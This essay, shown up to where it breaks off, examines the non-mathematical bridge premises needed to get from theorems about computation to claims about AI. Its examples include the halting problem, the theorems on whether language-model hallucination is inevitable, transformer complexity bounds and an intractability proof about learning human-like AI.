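# When a formal result supports a broader conclusion about AI or philosophy

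## What has to be added to a theorem before it says anything about the world

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and the philosophy of mind often cite theorems, models and computer calculations as proof that human-level AI is impossible, that it will arrive by a certain year, or that human minds are not machines. The mathematics is often correct, and people mostly disagree about which conclusions about AI or the mind it supports.

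The halting problem is a small example. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such an algorithm, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program, runs H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "loops". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. This makes H wrong about D, so no such algorithm can exist.

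Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. This leaves open whether any given program halts, and it does not rule out methods that settle a great many cases. For example, a program that counts down from ten to zero and then stops obviously halts. Thirteen years after the proof, Turing described a way to prove that a program halts, which is to find a whole number that falls with every step and cannot drop below zero. In the countdown, that number is the counter.

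A formal result is a theorem, a derivation inside a mathematical model, or the output of a defined computation. A broader conclusion is a claim about real AI systems, future dates or a philosophical position that goes beyond what the formal result states. To get from one to the other, an author needs at least one bridge premise, meaning a non-mathematical claim without which the conclusion does not follow. Here is the halting theorem with a broader conclusion that programmers used to draw from it:

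1. Formal result: no Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer, which follows fixed rules and writes on an unlimited tape) decides for every program and input whether the program halts.
2. Bridge premise: any step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow, a Turing machine can follow too.
3. Bridge premise: a tool for catching endless loops is useful only if it gives a correct yes or no for every program.
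4. Broader conclusion: nobody can build a useful tool for catching endless loops.

The proof makes only the first line certain. The claim about step-by-step procedures is a version of the Church–Turing thesis. Nearly all computer scientists accept the thesis, but it connects a mathematical definition to an informal idea of what a procedure is, so *Algorithms and the Limits of Computation*, a set of lecture notes from Ontario Tech University, presents it as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

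The claim about usefulness is false, even though Turing's theorem is true. A tool can answer "unknown" when it gets stuck, and if it does so rarely enough, programmers will be glad to have it. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, made this point in his 2011 editorial *Solving the Unsolvable*. He cited Terminator, a tool that had found subtle termination errors in Microsoft's software, and attributed its success to the way people write code, since most real programs that halt do so for fairly simple reasons. Ten years later, *Termination Analysis without the Tears* sorted existing methods into those with strong guarantees on a narrow range of programs and those with weak guarantees on a wide range, and looked for something in between.

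A quick way to find a bridge premise is to ask what a person could deny while accepting every line of the proof. If the premise is false, the argument fails, though the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

### Where errors enter

*An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics* (Bueno and Colyvan, 2011) gives a more general, three-stage account of how mathematics is applied. In immersion, someone maps the real situation onto a mathematical structure. In derivation, they draw consequences inside that structure. In interpretation, they translate those consequences back into claims about the situation.

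The bridges of Königsberg illustrate the stages. Ardourel, Barberousse and Imbert (2018) mention the bridges as an example of applied mathematics in *Inferential power, formalisms, and scientific models*. The old city had four areas of land and seven bridges, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Immersion turns each area into a point and each bridge into a line between two points. The derivation starts from the fact that a walker passing through a point uses two lines, one to arrive and one to leave. So every point except the start and the finish needs an even number of lines. In Königsberg all four points have an odd number (one has five, the others have three), and only two of them can be the start and the finish. Interpretation then applies this result to the city, which means that no walk can cross every bridge exactly once.

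Suppose the mapmaker missed a bridge. An eighth bridge between any two of the areas would give both an even number of bridges, leaving only two areas with an odd number, so the walk would be possible. The derivation would still be correct, but the conclusion about the city would be wrong because of an error in immersion. Now suppose the map is right, but a guidebook reports that mathematicians have proved nobody can see all seven bridges in one walk. This is an error in interpretation, because a walker can see all seven by crossing one of them twice.

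The halting theorem is about Turing machines, which have unlimited tape, so applying it to a laptop means treating the laptop's finite memory as unlimited. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it runs for more steps than that with no outside input, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for every real computer. This doesn't help in practice, because even a kilobyte of memory has more configurations than any machine could step through. So although a laptop's memory is finite, treating it as unlimited is still a decent guide to what programmers can do.

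Soto and Bueno (2019), in *A Framework for an Inferential Conception of Physical Laws*, allow for mismatches of this kind. On their version of the account, a mapping picks out only some features of its target, and the mathematics can contain extra structure that has no known counterpart in the world. They also hold that we can't tell whether a derived result is informative about the physical system until we interpret it.

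Räz and Sauer (2014), in *Outline of a Dynamical Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics*, find systematic problems in the account and propose a revision based on Einstein's work with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1912 and 1913, in which problems and mistakes helped to shape the theory. Ardourel and colleagues complain that Bueno and Colyvan call derivation the key step but barely explain how anyone carries it out. Both complaints are fair for a theory of scientific practice, but they matter less for judging a disputed argument, where usually nobody disputes the derivation. Ardourel and colleagues also hold that an inference from model to target, or the reverse, is legitimate only if the two are suitably related, and an author asserts that relation in the bridge premises.

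Often nobody states the added premise. The Web Directions essay *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* traces several theorems from the original papers to popular headlines. In its examples, the researchers stated their assumptions, but the people who repeated the results left them out.

### Some terms from the theory of computation

Most formal results about AI come from computability theory, which studies what algorithms can do at all, or from complexity theory, which studies what they can do with limited time and memory. In both fields, a "problem" is a family of questions. University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* gives the example "Is the number x prime?", which is one question for each value of x. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer for every input in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. Primality is a decidable problem,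 and halting is an undecidable one. Tasks with other kinds of output, such as adding two numbers, are called "computable" if an algorithm can do them.

Undecidability never applies to a single question. If the question is whether one particular program halts, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, though we may not know which. An existence result like this proves that an object with some property exists, but need not show how to find it. The universal approximation theorems are the existence results that come up most in AI. Roughly, they state that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some neural network approximates it as closely as one likes. They do not guarantee that the network is small enough to build or that training will find it.

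An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size *n*. When *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A problem is intractable if algorithms can solve it, but not in polynomial time.

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. So the step from "NP-hard"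 to "intractable" depends on an unproven conjecture, even before anyone applies the result to the world.

Hardness of this sort is usually a claim about the worst case, meaning the most difficult input of each size. Average-case performance, which weights inputs by their probability, can be quite different. A simple version of the sorting method quicksort takes about *n*² steps on a list of *n* items that is already in order, and far fewer on a typical shuffled one. Vardi noted in the same editorial that industrial programs for satisfiability perform impressively in practice, even though the problem is NP-hard.

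These claims are also asymptotic. They describe how the number of steps grows as the input grows without limit, and they ignore constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1,000*n*² steps is asymptotically better than one that takes *n*³, but it is slower for every input smaller than 1,000. Anyone who applies an asymptotic result to a real machine therefore needs a bridge premise that the inputs are large enough for the growth rate to outweigh the constant factors.

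An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing in a defined class can meet a defined requirement. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty results and principles of this kind that they thought relevant to AI. They sorted them by mechanism: limits on deduction, limits on induction, cases where different causes produce indistinguishable data, trade-offs between goals, and intractability. Although they want AI safety research to start from such limits, they found some of the theorems too specific, or dependent on implicit assumptions that restrict their application. Their table lists several entries as having no proof, among them Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target). It lists others as proven only under a condition, such as perfect information and infinite speed. They conclude that the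 deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security, but this does not rule out a guarantee of 99.9%.

### What sceptics of language models are claiming

Most current impossibility arguments concern language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which generate text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, restates the best-known ones in the terms above and asks what kind of limit each would place on "human-level language generation".

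| Kind of limit | The claim | An argument that Guerzhoy places there |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can generate human-level language | The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
| Intractable | A Turing machine could do it, but not in a feasible number of steps | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the "frame problem" (working out what an action leaves unchanged), which is intractable in general |
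| Unlearnable | A feasible program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world |
| Not representable | No setting of a language model's internal numbers would do it | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with older models that counted short runs of words |
| Category error | Generating human-level language is not a computational process at all | The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot lead to meaning |

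For the uncomputable and intractable kinds, Guerzhoy separates "is" claims from "may be" claims. Someone who asserts that human-level language *is* intractable has to prove it, while someone who asserts only that it *may be* intractable is offering a conjecture and has much less to defend. He reads Fodor as making the weaker claim, because nobody maintains that humans always solve the frame problem exactly.

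It can be unclear whether an argument makes a claim about computation. In a 2023 newspaper article, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. Guerzhoy points out that this could mean no language model can produce text that looks like moral thought, which is a claim about computation. It could also mean that nothing a language model produces would count as moral thought, in which case no theorem about computation could support or refute it. He thinks the second reading is the charitable one.

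Many of the arguments are about learnability, including some that sound stronger. LeCun's is one, because the universal approximation theorems suggest that a large enough network could contain a model of the world, which leaves open whether training on text would ever produce it. The 2024 argument that human-like AI cannot be learned, which was presented as a proof, is also about learnability.

Claims about what a model can learn are risky to make on intuition. In 2020 Bender and Koller saw the language model GPT-2 fail to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and predicted that the task was beyond any model trained purely on text. The prediction had some basis, since an older word-counting model that looks only at the last few words provably cannot add arbitrary integers. But GPT-3, from the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy concludes only that either more training data was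 enough or a model can learn something like a picture of the world from text alone.

Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments he can formalise are far from provable. One obstacle is that cognitive science has no exact description of human language ability for a theorem to be about. As a substitute, he proposes text that people, including experts, cannot tell from human text in any setting, though he concedes that some sceptics would reject this. Another obstacle is that the available complexity results concern the worst case, and human conversation need not be the worst case.

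He also questions whether a sceptic may assume P ≠ NP. Suppose that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with language, and that producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then, he argues, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. As it stands, this argument is too quick, because intractability is asymptotic and one success at one size doesn't contradict a claim about growth. But a sceptic who wants to rule out human-level AI has to claim that the problem is already out of reach at the size of a human being, not just that its difficulty grows quickly. The existence of human beings is evidence against that claim if it covers physical processes in general, but less so if it covers only one method of training.

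### Claims that AI is possible, or close

AI enthusiasts also need bridge premises. Someone might argue that a neural network can match human use of language because neural networks can approximate any continuous function. The theorem does establish that approximating networks exist, but the argument also requires that human use of language is, or comes close enough to, a function the theorem covers. If the conclusion is about something a company could build, the argument also requires that a network the company can afford is large enough, and that training on data it can obtain will find that network. Guerzhoy thinks that if a human-level system ever appears, its builders will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

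Claims about dates also need added assumptions, though they start from a computation instead of a theorem. A forecaster might fit a straight line to five years of AI test scores and find that it reaches the human average in March 2029. That date follows from the scores and the choice of a straight line, and anyone can check it. To conclude that human-level AI will arrive in 2029, the forecaster must also assume that scores will stay on the line after the last measurement, and that a system that matches people on the test will match them at the work the test stands for. The arithmetic supports neither assumption. An S-shaped curve might fit the same five years equally well and level off below the human average.

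## Read what was proved: quantifiers, limits and resources

It is worth writing out the formal result in full before arguing about bridge premises. When people repeat a theorem, they tend to drop the phrases "for every", "there exists", "as *n* grows" and "within this budget", and losing any of them can change the claim. The order of "for every" and "there exists" also matters. For example, "for every lock there exists a key that opens it" does not imply "there exists a key that opens every lock".

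### Is hallucination inevitable?

Researchers call a language model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argued that no model design or training data can eliminate them. Since meaning in the real world has no agreed formal definition, they worked in a simplified "formal world", where a function *f* assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. In this setting, a language model is any program that always finishes and returns an output. It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

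The proof uses a diagonal argument, much like Turing's proof about halting:

1. Take a family of models that an algorithm can list one after another. Xu and colleagues note that some such family contains every existing language model, because all of them run in polynomial time. Include each model at every stage of its training, and call the entries *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
2. List every possible input as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
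3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and fill in the outputs.
4. Go down the diagonal and define *f* to disagree with it. The correct output for *s*₀ is anything other than what *h*₀ returns for *s*₀, the correct output for *s*₁ is anything other than what *h*₁ returns for *s*₁, and so on.
5. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input.

This *f* is computable because an algorithm can run the relevant model and change its output. If the correct output for each input is instead chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models listed up to that point, each model errs on infinitely many inputs. The result holds for every computable model, since a single model can be treated as a family of one.

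In its most general form, the theorem is that for every model there exists an *f* that the model gets wrong. The mathematician starts with a model and builds *f* to contradict it, so *f* can differ from model to model. There is no computable *f* that every model gets wrong, because under these definitions a program that computes *f* counts as a language model and never gets *f* wrong. The proof does rule out a single training procedure that can learn every computable function from examples.

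Xu and colleagues extend the result to real chatbots on the premise that the formal world is part of the real world. But the argument also requires that people actually ask questions whose answers behave like the specially built *f*, and the proof gives no reason to expect this. The definition of hallucination is also very broad. Web Directions points out that a pocket calculator hallucinates by this standard, since it gets some computable functions wrong.

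Xu and colleagues write that their general theorem is "inapplicable" to models that receive outside information, since a model connected to a database, a search engine or a calculator can learn about *f* from something other than training examples. This exception again depends on the order of events. If someone fixes the database first and chooses *f* afterwards, the model and database together are just a larger program, and the diagonal argument works against it, but the argument fails if the database contains information about *f*. They also let a model reply "I don't know" any number of times, and apply the argument only when it answers a question it has not seen in training. Strictly, their definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch.

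### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, used a similar setting but asked how probable the errors are. In their version, inputs follow some probability distribution, training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and every training answer is acceptable. They do not assume that the true answers follow any pattern, or even that a program could compute them.

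They prove that one training method works for every set of true answers and every distribution. Given enough data, it pushes the probability of a hallucination below any threshold above zero, with any level of confidence short of certainty. The method is rote memorisation. It stores every training example and returns a blank for anything it has not seen. Very long inputs must be rare because the probabilities add up to one, so the proof sets a length beyond which inputs hardly ever occur and requires enough data to cover the shorter ones.

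This is compatible with the diagonal result, as a small example shows. Suppose inputs of length *k* have a total probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so an input has length 1 with probability 1/2, length 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. A model that is wrong about every input longer than 20 makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is 2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²² + ... = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove a stronger version of the negative result, in which every computable model errs infinitely often on the same set of true answers. No program can compute those answers, since such a program would be a model that gets them right. Their positive theorem covers this case too.

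Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, miss this distinction. They reuse the diagonal argument to derive infinitely many errors, then conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This doesn't follow, because an infinite set of errors can be as rare as the one above. Their printed proof also mistakenly assigns to input number *k* the model numbered *k* mod (*k* + 1), the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*. The construction therefore guarantees only one error for each listed model, although Xu and colleagues' method does prove the theorem. The paper also has separate statistical arguments about rare facts, which are more relevant to everyday errors.

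Suzuki and colleagues grant, however, that the positive theorem can require a huge amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁰ strings of 20 characters, about 4 × 10²⁸, and memorisation may need examples on that scale. They also show that without assumptions about the structure of language, no method does much better in the worst case. The order of the quantifiers matters too, because for every distribution some amount of data suffices, but no single amount suffices for every distribution unless one knows something about how quickly long inputs become rare. Suzuki and colleagues conclude only that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain it.

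### A theorem with an error rate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to the errors people meet in practice. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their main theorem is about base models. A base model is a network after pretraining, when it has learned to imitate a large body of text, and before post-training, when developers adjust its behaviour. The proof turns the base model into a classifier. Take a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The share of errors in the model's own output is then at least twice this classifier's error rate, minus two corrections:

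error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The first correction is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration. Roughly, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecast a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue ordinary pretraining tends to produce.

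For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the bound can be calculated from how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. The calculation uses an idea that goes back to Turing. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

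The 20% figure also assumes a very large training set. The full theorem subtracts 2/364 for birthdays and another (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million. For 10,000 it is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof gives a weaker guarantee for models trained on less data, but this doesn't mean that they make fewer errors.

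Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that every language model must hallucinate. They describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it poorly imitates the text it was meant to learn and is badly calibrated.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations after post-training to the way researchers grade models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined use this kind of grading. It suggests stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a guess that is 90%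 likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as abstaining. The proof about guessing is trivial, as the paper says. The explanation of real models also depends on the bridge premise that developers optimise their models for these tests.

### A complexity ceiling for language models

The other case concerns the phrases "within this budget" and "as *n* grows". *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models must fail at tasks above a certain level of complexity. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a list of *d* numbers. The network compares the tokens with one another in an operation called attention, which takes about *N*²·*d* steps for *N* tokens. The paper treats this as the computation needed to run the model.

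The Sikkas' theorem is that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a computational task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher, where *n* is less than *N*, then a language model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably hallucinate. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with some autonomy.) The proof, a short paragraph, cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. That theorem shows that with sufficiently more time, a computer can solve some problems that it cannot solve with less. The Sikkas infer that a model limited to *N*²·*d* steps will fail at any task that needs more.

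The time hierarchy theorem guarantees only that some problems need the extra time, but the Sikkas' theorem covers every task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher. O notation gives an upper limit on how fast the number of steps grows, so sorting a list is also O(*n*³), although good methods take far fewer steps. The statement therefore has to change to "tasks that need at least *n*³ steps". Even then, failing at a problem in this sense only requires getting some inputs wrong. The Sikkas also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by luck, without carrying out the task correctly.

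Their own measurements show that the formula is a poor guide to where failure starts. They ran the model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 17-token prompts and counted 109,243,372,873 operations each time. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives *d* as 3,072. *N*²·*d* is therefore 17² × 3,072 = 887,808, less than a thousandth of one percent of the operations they counted.

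A different rule of thumb comes much closer. For each token, the network uses most of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in one multiplication and one addition each. PromptLayer's *Llama-3.2-3B* page lists 3.21 billion parameters, so 17 tokens take about 2 × 3.21 billion × 17, or 109.1 billion, operations. The number of operations grows in proportion to *N*, not *N*². The Sikkas mention an *N*·*d*² term but drop it because they say *N* is usually much larger than *d*, although in their example *N* is 17 and *d* is 3,072.

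*N*²·*d* describes how the number of operations grows for very long prompts, and can be wildly wrong about the number for a short one. In a 17-token prompt, the largest *n* the theorem allows is 16, so an *n*³ task takes 4,096 steps, while the model performs 109 billion operations. At the measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, *n*³ doesn't overtake the model's operations until *n* passes 80,000. Counting operations therefore can't show that the model will fail at cubic tasks on short inputs, though it doesn't prove the model can do them, since most of those operations may be useless for the task. The Sikkas add that one can always write a prompt that demands more operations than the model performs, which is true of any computer with a time limit.

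### A slow method does not make a hard problem

In their examples, the Sikkas often treat the number of steps a known method takes as the number the problem requires. To prove that a problem needs many steps, one has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Xu and colleagues mention the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. A simple recursive program takes exponential time to compute them because it keeps recalculating the same values, while a program that stores those values takes linear time.

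One of the Sikkas' examples has a real lower bound. Listing every string of *k* tokens from a set of *n* takes at least *n*ᵏ steps, because there are *n*ᵏ strings to write. But the Sikkas extend the claim to any variant of the task, including counting the strings. Counting takes only a few multiplications, because the answer is *n*ᵏ. For strings of length 10 from two tokens, it is 1,024.

Their matrix example fails for another reason. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, and faster methods have existed since 1969. The two tables contain 2*n*² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has a length *N* of at least 2*n*² tokens. *N*² is then at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than *n*³, so even the schoolbook method fits within the budget that the Sikkas say it exceeds.

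They also consider an agent that has to check whether a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest. Comparing it with every alternative means checking about 10¹⁷ routes. The number is so large because they specify that the agent may not use bounds, heuristics or other shortcuts. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 stores the best partial routes and takes on the order of *n*²·2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. The 10¹⁷ figure therefore applies to only one way of solving the problem, though the problem remains hard for large *n* because the number of steps in Held and Karp's method still grows exponentially.

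The *N*²·*d* budget covers the calculation of one token. To write 1,000 tokens, the model repeats the process 1,000 times, each time with its earlier output as part of the input. Reasoning models rely heavily on this repetition to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models probably don't escape the limit, though they call this an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis to later work. Their first reason is that the basic operation has the same complexity as before, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than that. Their second is that the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning is far too small for many complex tasks. They cite work by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs.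 But they accept that several language models working together can do more than one model alone, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that includes agents.

The press mostly repeated the strong version. After Wired featured the paper in January 2026, Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* said the critical level of complexity was "pretty low", which an asymptotic argument can't establish. Futurism did mention that the paper had not been peer reviewed, and it reported Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired that developers can build components around a language model that overcome its limits. *The ceiling problem*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, described a limit that engineers can raise but never remove, because a transformer performs a finite amount of computation for each response. That amount is finite, but it grows with the length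 of the response.

### What transformers can compute, with and without a chain of thought

Other researchers have proved theorems on the question that the Sikkas left to intuition. A transformer that answers immediately sends its input through a fixed number of layers, so the number of stages in its calculation doesn't grow with the input. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) summarises the main results. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that no such transformer can recognise certain simple patterns across strings of every length, such as whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones (parity) or whether brackets are properly nested.

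Later theorems compare transformers with circuits of fixed depth. If a transformer uses "hard" attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring position, then AC⁰ circuits, which use only AND, OR and NOT gates, can compute everything the transformer can. With "saturated" attention, which averages over positions that tie for the highest score, the corresponding class is TC⁰, whose circuits can also check whether most of their inputs are on. That lets them compute parity, which AC⁰ circuits can't do. So anyone who repeats that "transformers can't compute parity" should say which kind of attention the proof assumed.

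Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers with a long enough chain of thought can compute anything a Turing machine can, if their numbers have unlimited precision. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal then proved that if a Turing machine solves a problem in *t*(*n*) steps, where *t*(*n*) is at least *n*, some transformer solves it with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to *t*(*n*). Their proof lets precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate *t*(*n*) steps of chain of thought in roughly *t*(*n*)² steps.

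This undermines the Sikkas' first reason. Each step of a Turing machine is tiny, but the machine can still carry out a cubic computation by taking enough of them. For any problem that a Turing machine solves in *n*³ steps, there exists a transformer that solves it with about *n*³ steps of reasoning. The Sikkas' point about token budgets still holds, because when *n* is 1,000, that is about a billion steps.

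In the newest of these theorems, Le and colleagues proved that even a slightly longer chain of thought lets transformers solve more problems. For any reasonable step limit *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and any ε above zero, transformers can solve some problems in about *r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ steps that none can solve in about *r*(*n*). For example, about *n*¹·⁰¹ steps are enough to solve some problems that no transformer can solve in about *n* steps.

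The proof starts from a much cruder result, that *t*(*n*)⁹ steps are more powerful than *t*(*n*), which follows from the earlier comparisons and the time hierarchy theorem. To show that smaller increases also add power, Le and colleagues add meaningless filler symbols to the input, so that the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. This lets them show that if a small increase in the step limit added no power, the next small increase would add none either. Repeating the argument would eventually make *t*(*n*)⁹ steps no more powerful than *t*(*n*), which contradicts the crude result.

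This theorem is better support for a token ceiling than the one the Sikkas offered. If the number of reasoning steps can grow only as a fixed power of the input length, there are problems that no transformer of this kind can solve within the limit. But this is still an asymptotic existence result, so it doesn't establish that contract review or travel booking is one of those problems, or give the input length at which a particular product would fail. The positive theorems are existence results too, and don't show that training would find the parameters used in the proofs.

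### Universal approximation

People make the same mistake in an optimistic direction with the universal approximation theorems. These theorems show that, for each continuous function and each margin of error, some network approximates the function within that margin. A smaller margin may need a much larger network.

Roughly, such a network can exist because any smooth curve over a fixed interval is close to a staircase with enough narrow steps, and a network can build a staircase by adding up simple units. If ten steps are enough for one input variable, a similar grid for two variables has 100 cells, and for 100 variables it has 10¹⁰⁰. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Suzuki and colleagues cite two 2020 papers that proved universal approximation for transformers, and note that it applies to both results. Later proofs avoid it by making stronger assumptions about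 the function.

Even if the network is small enough to build, a developer still has to find it. The proof constructs the network from the function itself, but the developer has only a finite number of examples. Two functions can agree on every training example and disagree almost everywhere else. The theorem supplies a network for each of them, so it gives no reason to think that training will arrive at the right one.

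Kalai and colleagues separate these problems when they discuss why a model makes errors. Sometimes no model of a given type can represent the right answer. Their example is an old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether the text is "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model's input is just "out of". It makes the same prediction for both, but one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so across the two sentences it is wrong at least half the time. Universal approximation removes this kind of obstacle.

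In other cases a suitable model exists, but the trained model is a poor fit. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and got the correct answer, 1.

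## Check that the formal terms mean what the conclusion needs

A proof supports claims about its terms only as the proof defines them. Words such as "human-like" and "general" also have ordinary meanings, and an author can use the defined meaning in the theorem but the ordinary one in the conclusion. The definition of hallucination that also covers pocket calculators was a minor example. In the arguments below, a change of meaning determines whether the formal result bears on human-level AI at all.

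### A proof about learning human-like AI

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that building systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They argue against the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, is bound to arrive soon if companies keep training models on human data. They grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a human exists in principle. But they deny that anyone could find it from data in a feasible amount of time, and infer that whatever companies build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

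The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia's data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future. Each item of data pairs a situation *s* with something a human might do in it, and the pairs come from a probability distribution *D*. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given a way of sampling from *D* and a maximum program length *K*, find a program *A* no longer than *K* that satisfies

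Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| + ε(*n*)

and succeed in finding one with probability at least δ(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the subset a human might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ| ÷ |*B*| is the chance level. If five out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 0.5% of the time. Both ε and δ can be small, but neither can shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. So Ingenia's method only has to work occasionally, and the program it finds only has to do slightly better than chance.

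To show that this is hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, along with a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

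1. Some efficient program of size at most *k* always gives the right *y* for *x*.
2. No program of size at most *k* is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to work out which case holds. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the extra term in the second case is only 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The two cases are nearly as different as they could be, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition.

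The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string *x* as a situation and each bit *y* as the behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run *M* on the samples many times, and test each program it returns on fresh samples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

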